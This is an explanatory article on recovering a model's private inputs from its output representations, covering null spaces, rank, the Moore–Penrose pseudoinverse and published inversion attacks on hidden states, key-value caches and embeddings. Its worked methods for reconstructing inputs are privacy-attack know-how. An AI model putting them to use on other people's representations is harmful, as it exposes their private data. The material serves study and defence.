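# Recovering a model's inputs from its output representations: when a linear layer can be inverted and what the pseudoinverse recovers

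## What does a linear layer do, and who might see its output?

A neural network turns its input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a loan application, into a list of numbers called a vector. It then computes further vectors from that one, step by step, until it has an answer. The intermediate vectors are the network's representations of the input. They look nothing like the original, and many organisations store or send them in places where they would hesitate to put the original. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, describe a common assumption that such vectors protect privacy simply because they are vectors.

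Whether that holds depends on how far someone with the representation can work backwards to the input. For a linear layer, the most common kind of step, this question has a complete answer. Anyone who knows the layer's weights can calculate which parts of the input the output determines and which it does not. Real networks put other operations between their linear layers, which complicates the problem, so it makes sense to start with the linear case.

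### The arithmetic

A vector is an ordered list of numbers, such as (3, 1, 1). A linear layer takes an input vector x with n entries and computes an output vector y with m entries:

y = Wx + b

Here W is the weight matrix, a grid of numbers learned in training, with m rows and n columns. Each row produces one output by multiplying each entry of x by the number in the same position in the row and adding the products. The layer then adds the bias b, a list of m constants. Software and many papers write vectors as rows, which reverses the order of the multiplication. PyTorch's *Linear*, the documentation for a widely used implementation, gives the formula as y = xAᵀ + b, where A, like W, has one row per output and one column per input.

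Someone who knows the bias b can subtract it from y to get Wx, so the examples below omit the bias.

The matrix W = [1 0 1; 0 1 1], where the semicolon separates the two rows, maps the input x = (3, 1, 1) to the output y = (4, 2). The first entry of y is 1·3 + 0·1 + 1·1 = 4, and the second is 0·3 + 1·1 + 1·1 = 2.

Suppose an attacker has the output (4, 2), knows W and wants to find x. They have two equations, x₁ + x₃ = 4 and x₂ + x₃ = 2, but three unknowns. The true input satisfies both equations, but so do (2, 0, 2) and (4, 2, 0), so the attacker can't identify the true input from the output alone, however much computing power they have. They can still subtract the second equation from the first to learn that x₁ − x₂ = 2, even though they can't determine any single entry of x.

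The inputs (3, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 2) differ by (1, 1, −1), which W maps to (0, 0). The null space of W is the set of all inputs that W maps to zero, which here is every multiple of (1, 1, −1). Adding any of these to an input leaves the output unchanged, so the candidates for x are all the vectors (3, 1, 1) + t(1, 1, −1), where t is any real number.

The row space is the set of all vectors that one can build by scaling and adding the rows of W. In the example it is a plane in three-dimensional space, perpendicular to the null space. Every input splits in exactly one way into a row-space part and a null-space part, and the output determines the row-space part completely while carrying no trace of the other. For (3, 1, 1) the split is (2, 0, 2) + (1, 1, −1). (It is no accident that (2, 0, 2) turns up again: it is what the pseudoinverse, the standard substitute for a missing inverse, returns from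 (4, 2).)

The rank of W is the number of independent directions in its row space. It can't exceed m or n, and the rank plus the dimension of the null space always equals n. In the example, that is 2 + 1 = 3.

A map is injective, or one-to-one, if it never sends two different inputs to the same output. The example matrix is not injective because it is wide, meaning it has more columns than rows. Georgia Tech's textbook section *One-to-one and Onto Transformations* explains that a wide matrix is never injective, while a tall one may or may not be. Its example of a tall matrix that isn't injective has four rows and three columns, and the third column is all zeros, so the third input coordinate never affects the output.

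### Where models use linear layers

Image models often start with a linear layer. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into square patches. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels with three colour values each is a list of 768 numbers, and a linear layer converts it into a vector of the model's working width. That width is 768 in the Base version, which makes the matrix square, and 1,024 in the Large version, which makes it tall. The model then adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position. An attacker with the weights can subtract this vector, just like a bias.

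The classifier at the other end is also a linear layer. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues adapted the model to a particular task, they used a single linear layer to turn the final vector into one score per class. For a model of width 1,024, this matrix is slightly wide with ImageNet's 1,000 classes and extremely wide with ten.

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An embedding is a vector that represents a token or, in search systems, a whole text or image. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a learned matrix with one embedding per vocabulary token, and it begins by looking up the embeddings of the tokens in the text (*How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, 2024). Its layers then update the vector at each position. The vector at one position and one layer is called a hidden state.

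Inside each layer, attention lets a position use information from earlier positions. Linear layers compute two vectors, a key and a value, from each hidden state. The key determines how strongly later positions attend to this one, and the value carries the content they receive. After the last layer, another linear layer turns the hidden state into logits, which are raw scores, one per vocabulary token. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities.

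In recent models these matrices are far from square. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the smallest Llama 3 model has a width of 4,096 and 32 attention heads (parallel copies of the mechanism), but only 8 sets of keys and values. Each head works with 4,096 / 32 = 128 numbers, so a full key has 8 × 128 = 1,024 entries. The reduction is larger in OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which map a width of 2,880 to keys of 8 × 64 = 512 entries, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The Llama designers used fewer sets of keys and values for speed and memory, and any effect on privacy is a by-product.

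The final layer instead has more outputs than inputs, because it produces one score for each token in the vocabulary. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026) lists vocabularies of 32,000 tokens for Llama 2, 128,256 for Llama 3 and 202,048 for Llama 4, all far larger than the hidden state. *Mini-Sequence Transformer* (2024) noted that the ratio of vocabulary size to hidden size was growing from one model generation to the next.

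| Linear layer | Outputs (rows) | Inputs (columns) | Smallest possible null space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Vision Transformer Base, patch embedding | 768 | 768 | 0 |
| Vision Transformer Large, patch embedding | 1,024 | 768 | 0 |
| Vision Transformer Large, 1,000-class scores | 1,000 | 1,024 | 24 |
| Llama 3 8B, keys | 1,024 | 4,096 | 3,072 |
| gpt-oss, keys | 512 | 2,880 | 2,368 |
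| Llama 3 8B, logits | 128,256 | 4,096 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Scout, logits | 202,048 | 5,120 | 0 |

The last column is n − m, or zero if that is negative. It gives the number of independent input directions the layer must lose because of its shape. The layer can lose more than this, so a zero does not guarantee that recovery works.

### Where representations leave their owner's hands

This matters mainly because models often run partly or entirely on machines that the data's owner doesn't control.

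In shared inference, a user's device runs the first layers and sends hidden states to someone else's server, which runs the rest. *What Does the Server See?* (2026) assumes an "honest-but-curious" server operator, who follows the protocol but tries to rebuild the prompt from the hidden states. Language-model providers also keep the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Shadow in the Cache*, report that providers almost always store and move this cache unencrypted for speed. Vector databases hold embeddings of documents so that software can search them by meaning. In joint models, several firms that hold different facts about the same customers make predictions together. In the version that *PRIVEE* (2025) studies, each firm sends embeddings of its data to a coordinator. Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth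 Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, point out that outside safety auditors may also receive hidden states to check a model for factual errors or attempts to bypass its safeguards.

Reconstructing a model's training data from its weights or gradients (the correction signals that pass backward during training) is a separate problem. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) calls it model inversion, and *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) distinguishes backward gradients from the forward activations that matter here.

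### What the attacker has

An inversion attack is an attempt to reconstruct a private input from a representation that a model computed from it. A claim that an attack works means little without details of its setup and scoring. Politis and Pappas (2026), who present a framework for testing such attacks in *LLM-Attack Suite*, ask researchers to record what the attacker observes and knows, how much computation the attack uses, which data it runs on and how they score the result.

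An observer may see a complete hidden state or only a model's final scores. *Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical Federated Learning* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank and a financial technology firm that use a joint model to assess credit-card applicants. The bank knows each applicant's age and income, and the firm knows their deposits and online shopping habits. Cryptography can hide every intermediate step, so that the bank sees only the final scores. A bank acting as an attacker tries to infer the firm's data from those scores and its own data.

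The algebra above also requires W, which is often available. A cloud company that runs a model has its weights, and anyone can download the weights of an open model. In the credit example, the bank receives the weights because it must be able to explain its decisions. But an auditor may see only the hidden states, and a customer of a commercial embedding service can submit texts and collect vectors without seeing the weights. An attacker without the weights still needs other access or data. According to *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), all the reconstruction attacks it surveys require either access to the embedding model or a set of leaked texts with their embeddings.

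In an intermediate case, the attacker has the public version of a model, but the target is a privately fine-tuned copy. Politis and Pappas tested this on GPT-2, using hidden states from the sixth layer and 32-token passages from Wikipedia. Their attack recovered 13.71% of passages perfectly with the public weights of the early layers. It recovered 20.23% with the exact fine-tuned weights, so keeping those weights secret weakened the attack but did not stop it.

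### What counts as success

The strictest standard is recovering the exact input, which for text means every token. Scores on this standard can be much lower than token-by-token scores. The attack with public weights that recovered 13.71% of passages perfectly also got 94.20% of individual tokens right. These figures are roughly consistent with independent errors, which would make the chance of getting 32 tokens in a row right 0.942³², or about 15%.

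Token scores also need a baseline. In a separate test by Politis and Pappas, a simpler attack recovered similar shares of the tokens in source code (64.94%) and Wikipedia text (63.25%). Always guessing the most common token would have scored 20.31% on the code but only 2.64% on Wikipedia, so the attack extracted quite a bit more from the Wikipedia text.

Under a looser standard, a close estimate counts as recovery. For numerical data, Luo, Wu and colleagues use the mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between guess and truth. Guessing (2, 0, 2) when the input was (3, 1, 1) gives an error of 1. For text, researchers measure overlap in wording or similarity in meaning, and these measures can give very different pictures of the same attack. Elaasar and Lopes attacked embeddings of short health-related instructions. They recovered 47.4% of the instructions exactly (ignoring capitals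 and surrounding spaces) from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, against 14.8% from an older open model, GTR-base. Yet the text recovered from each model scored above 87 out of 100 on a common measure of similarity in meaning. Someone who saw only those scores would miss the threefold difference in exact recovery and couldn't tell whether the attack got a name or a dosage right.

Often the attacker only wants one sensitive attribute, such as a name, a diagnosis or a salary, and can sometimes recover it even when the full input can't be recovered. In the running example, suppose x₁ is a customer's income and x₂ is their spending. The attacker can't determine either, but knows exactly how much the customer saves.

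Counting only the passages recovered in full can similarly overstate how well a defence protects text. When Politis and Pappas tested a defence that blends each hidden state with a decoy, their attacks recovered at most 1.48% of passages in full, but still recovered between 47.85% and 66.15% of the names.

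## When does the output determine the input exactly?

The output y = Wx determines the input x if and only if the null space of W contains only the zero vector. If two inputs x and x′ have the same output, then W(x − x′) = Wx − Wx′ = 0, so their difference lies in the null space. If the null space contains only zero, the two inputs must be the same. If it also contains a nonzero vector v, then x and x + v have the same output for every x, so the output does not determine the input.

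The null space contains only the zero vector when the rank equals n, the number of inputs. The matrix then has full column rank, which means that none of its n columns is a linear combination of the others.

This condition depends on W and not on x. For an attacker who knows nothing else about x, the output of a linear layer therefore determines either every input exactly or none. Even when it doesn't determine all of x, the output still determines any entry where every vector in the null space has a zero. In the running example, the null vector (1, 1, −1) has no zeros, so the output determines none of the three entries.

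### Square, tall and wide layers

If W is square, with n inputs and n outputs, and has rank n, it has an ordinary inverse W⁻¹, and x = W⁻¹y. For example, [2 1; 1 1] maps (2, 1) to (5, 3), and its inverse [1 −1; −1 2] maps (5, 3) back to (2, 1).

The matrix [1 2; 2 4] is also square but has no inverse. Its second row is twice its first, so the second output is always twice the first and adds no information. The inputs (3, 1), (1, 2) and (5, 0) all produce (5, 10). The rank is 1, and the null space consists of the multiples of (2, −1).

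A tall matrix has more outputs than inputs. It can't have an ordinary inverse, but if it has full column rank, it has a left inverse, a matrix that undoes W when applied after it. To derive one, multiply both sides of y = Wx by Wᵀ, which is W with its rows and columns swapped. This gives Wᵀy = WᵀWx. The matrix WᵀW is square, with n rows and n columns, and it is invertible. (If WᵀWv = 0, then vᵀWᵀWv = 0 too. That number is the squared length of Wv, so Wv = 0, and full column rank then forces v = 0.) Multiplying by its inverse leaves x alone on one side:

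x = (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀy

Take W = [1 0; 0 1; 1 1] and y = (2, 3, 5). Then WᵀW = [2 1; 1 2], whose inverse is ⅓[2 −1; −1 2], and Wᵀy = (2 + 5, 3 + 5) = (7, 8). The input is ⅓(14 − 8, −7 + 16) = (2, 3).

In this example, an attacker could have read x off the first two outputs. Real layers mix all their inputs into every output, so an attacker would need the formula to recover x. The third output is redundant because it always equals the sum of the first two. An attacker who observed (2, 3, 6) would know that something had disturbed the output, since no input could have produced it.

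A wide matrix has a null space of at least n − m dimensions, so no choice of weights lets an attacker recover an arbitrary input from a wide layer's output. However, if x can only be one of a limited list of vectors, a few outputs may be enough to identify it.

### The first layer of a vision model

Vision Transformers come in all three shapes. *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (2020) introduced two versions narrower than Base, Tiny and Small, with widths of 192 and 384. The patch size matters as much as the width. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels contains 768 numbers, one of 32 by 32 contains 3,072, and one of 8 by 8 contains 192.

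Liu, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Approximate Nullspace Augmented Finetuning for Robust Vision Transformers*, computed the null spaces of these patch layers from the weights of pretrained models. The table compares their measurements with the smallest null space that each layer's shape allows.

| Model and patch size | Inputs per patch | Outputs | Smallest possible null space | Measured null space |
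|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny, 16×16 | 768 | 192 | 576 | 576 |
| Small, 16×16 | 768 | 384 | 384 | 384 |
| Small, 32×32 | 3,072 | 384 | 2,688 | 2,688 |
| Base, 8×8 | 192 | 768 | 0 | 0 |
| Base, 16×16 | 768 | 768 | 0 | 2 |
| Base, 32×32 | 3,072 | 768 | 2,304 | 2,304 |
| Large, 16×16 | 768 | 1,024 | 0 | 0 |
| Large, 32×32 | 3,072 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 2,048 |

Seven of the eight layers have full rank, so they lose input directions only when the output has fewer dimensions than the input. The square layer loses two directions even though its output has enough dimensions to keep them.

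The Small model with 16×16 patches discards half of each patch's dimensions in its first step, and later layers can't restore them. Liu and colleagues added null-space noise to an image, which visibly changed the picture but left the patch embeddings, and therefore the model's prediction, unchanged. An attacker who collected every later hidden state still couldn't distinguish the two pictures.

Newer model families show a similar spread. The smallest public DINOv3 model has a width of 384 and the largest a width of 4,096, according to *Lightweight Distillation of SAM 3 and DINOv3 for Edge-Deployable Individual-Level Livestock Monitoring* (2026). All of them use 16×16 patches, according to *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026), so the smallest must discard at least 384 dimensions per patch, while the largest has more than five outputs for every input.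 On this count, the larger model's first layer is worse at hiding the image.

### Do trained layers have full rank?

Exact recovery requires at least as many outputs as inputs, but this is not sufficient, even when every input affects every output. The matrix [1 1; 2 2; 3 3] has three outputs for two inputs, yet every output is a multiple of x₁ + x₂.

Random matrices almost never fail in this way. A matrix with independent entries from a continuous distribution, such as a bell curve, has the largest possible rank with probability one. A square or tall matrix falls short of this rank only if some column lies in the span of the columns before it. That span has fewer dimensions than the space around it, like a sheet of paper in a room, so a random column has zero probability of landing in it. The same argument works for the rows of a wide matrix.

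Networks usually start training from random weights, so their layers begin with full rank. Training then changes the weights in ways that are far from random, so the rank of a trained layer has to be measured, usually by computing the singular values of W. These are the factors by which W stretches or shrinks its principal input directions. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values.

*AdaDecode* (2025) examined the final-layer weight matrices of three language models and found full column rank in all of them: 4,096 for Llama 3.1 8B, 5,120 for CodeLlama 13B and 8,192 for CodeLlama 34B. The smallest singular values were 1.45, 1.10 and 0.84, all well above zero. Someone who has the weights and all 128,256 logits of Llama 3.1 8B can therefore compute the vector of 4,096 numbers that entered the final layer. These measurements are much better evidence than the paper's argument that the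 matrices must have full rank because natural language is so complex.

The matrices in attention layers also tend to have full rank. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) tracked the attention matrices of a 12-layer language model over 30,000 training steps, and the smallest singular value did not collapse to zero in any layer. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) found that every matrix in the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small had the maximum rank of 64, although a few singular values were close to zero.

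A layer reported as "full rank" is not always injective. The key matrix of one GPT-2 head maps 768 numbers to 64, so even at its full rank of 64 it loses 704 dimensions of the input. The same head's output matrix maps 64 numbers to 768, so at rank 64 it loses none.

A low rank is weak evidence that a layer discards information from its inputs. *Understanding Transformers for Time Series* (2025) counted the singular values above a small threshold in query matrices, which compute the vectors that attention compares with the keys. As model width increased, the count grew almost proportionally in T5, a language model, but stayed low in Chronos, a family of forecasting models. The paper attributes the low count in Chronos to its inputs, which occupy only a few directions, so a low-rank matrix can still capture most of the information in them.

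#### When is a singular value zero?

Computers store weights with limited precision, so a measured singular value is almost never exactly zero. As *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024) explains, standard software counts any value below a cutoff as zero, and the cutoff depends on the precision of the numbers. For example, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) collected GPT-2 small's final hidden vectors from 10,000 queries and found only 757 independent directions instead of the expected 768. When the model ran with 64-bit numbers instead of its default 16-bit format, all 768 appeared, though the last dozen or so singular values were much smaller than the rest.

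The two missing directions in the square patch layer could have a similar explanation. A result about large random matrices, the Marchenko–Pastur law, makes square layers the likeliest place for it. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, used this law as a baseline for trained language models. For a matrix with m ≤ n and independent random entries of mean zero and standard deviation σ, the law puts the singular values between

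σ√n · (1 − √(m/n)) and σ√n · (1 + √(m/n)).

(For a tall matrix, m and n are swapped.) When one side is four times as long as the other, the largest singular value is about three times the smallest. When the matrix is square, the lower limit is zero, so even an invertible random matrix has some singular values close to zero. Training can push them lower. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained with strong weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step, so the singular values of directions that training does little to maintain could shrink toward zero. This is a guess about the two missing directions, and counting dimensions can't confirm it. How much a nearly singular matrix hampers an attacker depends on noise and rounding.

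#### Low effective rank is not low rank

Some papers describe trained matrices as having a low "effective" or "stable" rank. The stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest one. A few large singular values can make it small even if none of the others is zero, so a low stable rank doesn't necessarily mean that the layer has discarded most of its input.

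Fan (2026), in *Q-First*, measured a stable rank of 47.6 for the query matrices of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model with a width of 1,024. Random matrices of the same shape had a stable rank of 350.7. Yet it took 918 directions to account for 99% of the sum of the trained matrices' squared singular values. When Fan cut the query and key matrices to rank 48, the model's prediction error rose by 1.92 bits per byte of text, a severe loss. Even at rank 512, the error rose by 0.15 bits per byte.

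Researchers disagree about how much small singular values matter to a model. *VeFA* (2025) examined an image model and two language models, found that their matrices were full rank, and concluded that the weakest directions probably don't encode anything stable or meaningful. Staats and colleagues found that removing small singular values from language models made their predictions worse, especially after fine-tuning. This disagreement doesn't affect exact recovery, because a direction with a nonzero singular value carries part of the input to the output even if it is useless to the model.

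### Combining several layers

An observer often has several outputs that a model computed from the same x. If y₁ = W₁x and y₂ = W₂x, stacking W₁ on top of W₂ gives one matrix that maps x to both outputs. Its null space contains only the vectors that both W₁ and W₂ map to zero, so two layers that each lose information can together determine x exactly.

If the attacker in the running example also learns that x₁ = 3, the stacked matrix becomes [1 0 1; 0 1 1; 1 0 0], which is invertible. Then x₁ + x₃ = 4 gives x₃ = 1, and x₂ + x₃ = 2 gives x₂ = 1. Learning that x₁ − x₂ = 2 would not help, because the attacker can already compute it from the outputs. The attacker can test whether a new row removes the ambiguity by multiplying it by the null vector (1, 1, −1) and checking that the result is nonzero. The row (1, 0, 0) gives 1, and (1, −1, 0) gives 0.

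The key matrices of attention heads can be stacked in the same way. A single head in GPT-2 small maps a 768-entry input to a 64-entry key, but the 12 heads in a layer produce 12 × 64 = 768 key entries. The stacked matrix is square and can be inverted as long as no head repeats directions that the other heads already cover. Newer models with fewer sets of keys and values produce fewer key entries to stack.

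Two linear layers in a row compute W₂W₁x, plus a known constant from the biases. Whatever W₁ maps to zero stays zero, so the product can't have a higher rank than W₁. Every output of the product is also an output of W₂, so its rank can't exceed that of W₂ either. The rank of a chain of linear layers is therefore at most the lowest rank of any layer in it, which is at most the smallest width in the chain.

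A chain of linear layers can lose information even when its product is a square matrix. For example, applying the tall matrix [1 0; 0 1; 1 1] after the running matrix gives [1 0 1; 0 1 1; 1 1 2], which is 3 by 3 but has rank 2 and still maps (1, 1, −1) to zero. Similarly, the value and output matrices of one GPT-2 head multiply to a 768 by 768 matrix with a rank of only 64.

The product's rank can be lower than this bound. For example, the matrix [1 0; 0 0] keeps only the first entry of x, and [0 0; 0 1] keeps only the second. Each has rank 1, but applying one after the other maps every x to zero, so their product has rank 0.

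Engineers sometimes build such bottlenecks on purpose to save parameters. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) compared several ways of building large weight matrices from smaller ones. In layers with a narrow middle step, the singular values dropped sharply after the chosen rank. Layers built as Kronecker products, which arrange scaled copies of one small matrix in a grid, had no such drop across all 768 singular values, so compressing a layer's weights does not necessarily make it discard information about its input.

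Classifiers are an extreme case, because the chain ends in only a few scores. In *Inverting Neural Networks*, Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues (2026) trained networks with one, two and six linear layers to recognise handwritten digits, using invertible functions between the layers. They then worked backwards from the scores they wanted, adding a random null-space vector at each linear layer. The resulting images looked a little like digits for the one-layer network and like noise for the deeper ones, but the networks gave every image a probability of at least 0.9 for the intended digit. An attacker who inverts scores this way gets an image that fits them but may look nothing like the original.

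The rule about the narrowest layer applies only when everything passes through that layer. Transformers add each block's output to its input. For a single linear layer, the next step therefore receives x + Wx, which equals (I + W)x, where I is the identity matrix. I + W can have full rank even when W has rank 64, or rank 1.

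## What does the pseudoinverse return when exact recovery is impossible?

When many inputs fit the same output, an attacker who wants a single estimate usually chooses the shortest one, where length is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Multiplying the output by the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse, written W⁺, gives this estimate. It equals the true input minus its null-space part.

### Origin and definition

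Eliakim Hastings Moore, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, presented the pseudoinverse in a 1920 lecture to the American Mathematical Society as a counterpart to the inverse for matrices that don't have one. Ben-Israel writes in *The Moore of the Moore–Penrose Inverse* that Moore's notation was so idiosyncratic that his work was already being forgotten during his lifetime. Arne Bjerhammar described the same matrix in a 1951 paper on surveying calculations, and Roger Penrose rediscovered it in 1955 as a student at Cambridge. According to the centenary review *The Moore–Penrose inverse* (2021), it became widely used only after Penrose's paper.

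Penrose defined W⁺ by four conditions. *What Is a Generalized Inverse of a Matrix?* (2020) explains what they guarantee:

1. WW⁺W = W. If some input produced y, then the estimate W⁺y produces y too.
2. W⁺WW⁺ = W⁺. Passing the estimate through the layer and inverting again returns the same estimate.
3. WW⁺ is symmetric, meaning that it equals its own transpose. Together with WW⁺W = W, this ensures that W⁺y fits y as closely as possible when no input fits exactly.
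4. W⁺W is symmetric. Together with WW⁺W = W, this ensures that W⁺y is the shortest input that fits when several do.

Only one matrix meets all four conditions. Suppose B and C both do. Then WB and WC are both the orthogonal projection onto the set of possible outputs, which replaces any vector with the nearest one in that set. Only one matrix does this, so WB = WC. Similarly, BW and CW are both the orthogonal projection onto the row space, so BW = CW. Therefore B = BWB = BWC = CWC = C.

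If some of the conditions are dropped, matrices other than the pseudoinverse also qualify. For the running example W = [1 0 1; 0 1 1], the matrix G = [1 0; 0 1; 0 0] meets every condition except the symmetry of GW. Given the output (4, 2), G returns (4, 2, 0), which produces that output but is not the shortest input that does.

When W has an ordinary inverse, W⁺ equals it. When W has full column rank, W⁺ is the left inverse (WᵀW)⁻¹Wᵀ from the previous section. A wide matrix whose rows are independent has a similar formula, which Barata and Hussein (2011), in *The Moore-Penrose Pseudoinverse. A Tutorial Review of the Theory*, derive:

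W⁺ = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹

For the running example, WWᵀ = [2 1; 1 2], and the formula gives W⁺ = ⅓[2 −1; −1 2; 1 1]. Applying W⁺ to (4, 2) gives ⅓(8 − 2, −4 + 4, 4 + 2) = (2, 0, 2).

### Construction from singular values

Some matrices have neither independent rows nor independent columns, so neither formula works. The singular value decomposition covers every case. It writes W as a product of three matrices:

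W = UΣVᵀ

The columns of V are n perpendicular unit vectors v₁, …, vₙ in the input space, and the columns of U are m perpendicular unit vectors u₁, …, uₘ in the output space. The matrix Σ has the same shape as W, with the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. W maps vᵢ to σᵢuᵢ. If W has rank r, only the first r singular values are positive. The vectors v₁ to vᵣ span the row space, and the remaining vᵢ span the null space.

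To build W⁺, transpose Σ, replace each nonzero singular value σᵢ with 1/σᵢ, and leave the zeros alone. Calling the result Σ⁺, the pseudoinverse is W⁺ = VΣ⁺Uᵀ. Applied to an output, it gives

W⁺y = (u₁ᵀy / σ₁)v₁ + … + (uᵣᵀy / σᵣ)vᵣ

Each term measures how much of y lies along one output direction, undoes the stretching and puts the result back along the matching input direction. (Software applies its cutoff here too, because dividing by very small singular values magnifies errors.)

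The matrix in the running example has singular values √3 and 1. The corresponding input directions are (1, 1, 2)/√6 and (1, −1, 0)/√2, and the null direction is (1, 1, −1)/√3. For y = (4, 2), the two terms are (1, 1, 2) and (1, −1, 0), which add up to (2, 0, 2).

### Why the estimate is the row-space part of the input

W multiplies the component of x along each vᵢ by σᵢ, and W⁺ divides it by σᵢ again, so every component in the row space comes back unchanged. W sets the components in the null space to zero, and W⁺ leaves them at zero. The matrix W⁺W is therefore the orthogonal projection onto the row space, and

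W⁺y = W⁺Wx = x − (the null-space part of x)

In the running example, W⁺W = ⅓[2 −1 1; −1 2 1; 1 1 2]. It maps (3, 1, 1) to (2, 0, 2) and the null vector (1, 1, −1) to zero.

The estimate W⁺y is also the shortest input that fits. Every fitting input equals W⁺y + v for some v in the null space. Since v is perpendicular to W⁺y, the squared length of the sum is the squared length of W⁺y plus that of v, which is smallest when v = 0. The estimate is therefore never longer than the true input. In the example, the inputs that produce (4, 2) are (2, 0, 2) + t(1, 1, −1), with squared length 8 + 3t². The estimate has t = 0 and squared length 8, while the true input has t = 1 and squared length 11.

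If no input produces y exactly, W⁺y is the shortest of the inputs whose outputs come closest to y. The tall matrix [1 0; 0 1; 1 1] from the previous section cannot produce (2, 3, 6). The pseudoinverse returns (7/3, 10/3), which misses each output by 1/3. The squared errors add up to 1/3, compared with 1 for the input (2, 3), which matches the first two outputs and misses the third by 1.

Barata and Hussein warn that the pseudoinverse of a product is not always the product of the pseudoinverses in reverse order. This matters when an attacker faces several linear layers in a row. Suppose a second layer keeps only the first output of the running example, so the attacker sees only the number 4. The combined layer is [1 0 1], and its pseudoinverse returns (2, 0, 2). Inverting the layers one at a time gives (8/3, −4/3, 4/3), which also produces 4 but is longer and, in this case, further from the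 true input (3, 1, 1). The attacker gets the shortest estimate by multiplying the weight matrices together before inverting.

Some systems compute this estimate as part of their normal operation. *LightSplit* (Cihangiroglu, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2026) lets clients train a network jointly with a server without sending it their full hidden vectors. In one setup, each image produces a vector of 4,096 numbers, which the client multiplies by a fixed random matrix W to reduce it to between 128 and 512 numbers. The rows of W are perpendicular and have length 1, so WWᵀ is the identity and W⁺ equals Wᵀ. The server knows W and multiplies the reduced vector by Wᵀ to estimate the original 4,096 numbers.

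In another version of LightSplit, the server trains a small neural network to do this instead. Cihangiroglu and colleagues argue that this network can't recover what the projection discarded, because it receives the same numbers. The discarded part can't be calculated exactly from those numbers, but a trained network can estimate some of it if that part tends to vary with what survives.

### A perfect fit does not confirm the estimate

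An attacker can't confirm that an estimate is the true input by passing it through the layer. The estimate (2, 0, 2) produces (4, 2), the output the attacker observed, but the true input was (3, 1, 1).

Now suppose the true input is (1, 2, 3). Its output is (4, 5), and the pseudoinverse returns ⅓(8 − 5, −4 + 10, 4 + 5) = (1, 2, 3). Recovery is exact because (1, 2, 3) is the first row of W plus twice the second, so it lies in the row space. The fit is perfect in both cases because WW⁺y = y whenever y is a possible output, by the first Penrose condition. The attacker therefore can't use the fit to tell whether the estimate is right.

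Being shortest isn't evidence that the estimate is right either. The alternative (4, 2, 0), which G returned, is exactly as far from the true input (3, 1, 1) as (2, 0, 2) is. Which input is shortest also depends on the units. If the attacker measures x₃ in units a tenth as large, so that the true input becomes (3, 1, 10), the pseudoinverse of the rescaled matrix returns about (3.94, 1.94, 0.59). In the original units that is (3.94, 1.94, 0.06), which is far from (2, 0, 2). When the inputs combine incomes with ages, as in a credit application, the choice of units is arbitrary, which makes the part of the estimate that depends on it arbitrary too.

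Setting the null-space part to zero still makes sense if the attacker has no reason to think that any null-space vector v is more likely than −v, because zero is then the guess with the lowest expected squared error. An attacker who knows statistics of the data can use them to make a better guess.

### Attributes that the output still determines

Many single attributes an attacker might want are weighted sums of the input's entries, aᵀx = a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ, where a is the vector of weights. The output determines aᵀx if and only if a lies in the row space of W.

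If a is in the row space, it is a combination of the rows, so a = Wᵀc for some c. Then aᵀx = cᵀWx = cᵀy, which the attacker can compute from the output. If a is not in the row space, it has a nonzero null-space part a₀. Adding a suitable multiple of a₀ to x can give aᵀx any value without changing the output. Without other knowledge, the attacker therefore learns either the exact value of aᵀx or nothing about it.

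Statisticians call such a sum "estimable", and *Chapter 16 Gauss-Markov Theory* gives the same row-space condition. According to documentation from SAS, a statistical software company, the choice of generalized inverse doesn't affect these sums. In the running example, (2, 0, 2) and (4, 2, 0) differ in every entry, but both give the correct difference x₁ − x₂ = 2.

The output of a wide layer can determine one input exactly but not the others, even when every output entry mixes all the inputs. For example, suppose the layer is [1 1 1; 1 2 2] and x₁ is a salary. Twice the first row minus the second is (1, 0, 0), so the salary is always 2y₁ − y₂. The input (3, 4, 0) produces (7, 11), and 2·7 − 11 = 3. The pseudoinverse returns (3, 2, 2), which has the correct salary but replaces the other two entries with their average.

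Anyone with the weights can check for this before seeing any outputs. The diagonal entries of W⁺W lie between 0 and 1, and an entry of 1 means the layer fully exposes the corresponding input. The entries are 1, ½ and ½ for the salary layer and ⅔, ⅔ and ⅔ for the running example. They always add up to the rank, which is 2 in both cases. Only the salary layer fully exposes an input, so the rank alone does not show whether a particular attribute is safe.

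### How much of an input survives on average?

When every input direction is equally likely, the pseudoinverse recovers, on average, a fraction rank/n of the input's squared length. This is true, for example, when the entries are independent draws from the same bell curve centred on zero.

The input has one component along each of v₁, …, vₙ. Since the input is equally likely to point in any direction, each component has the same expected share of its squared length, 1/n. The pseudoinverse recovers the r components in the row space and loses the rest, so on average it recovers r/n of the squared length.

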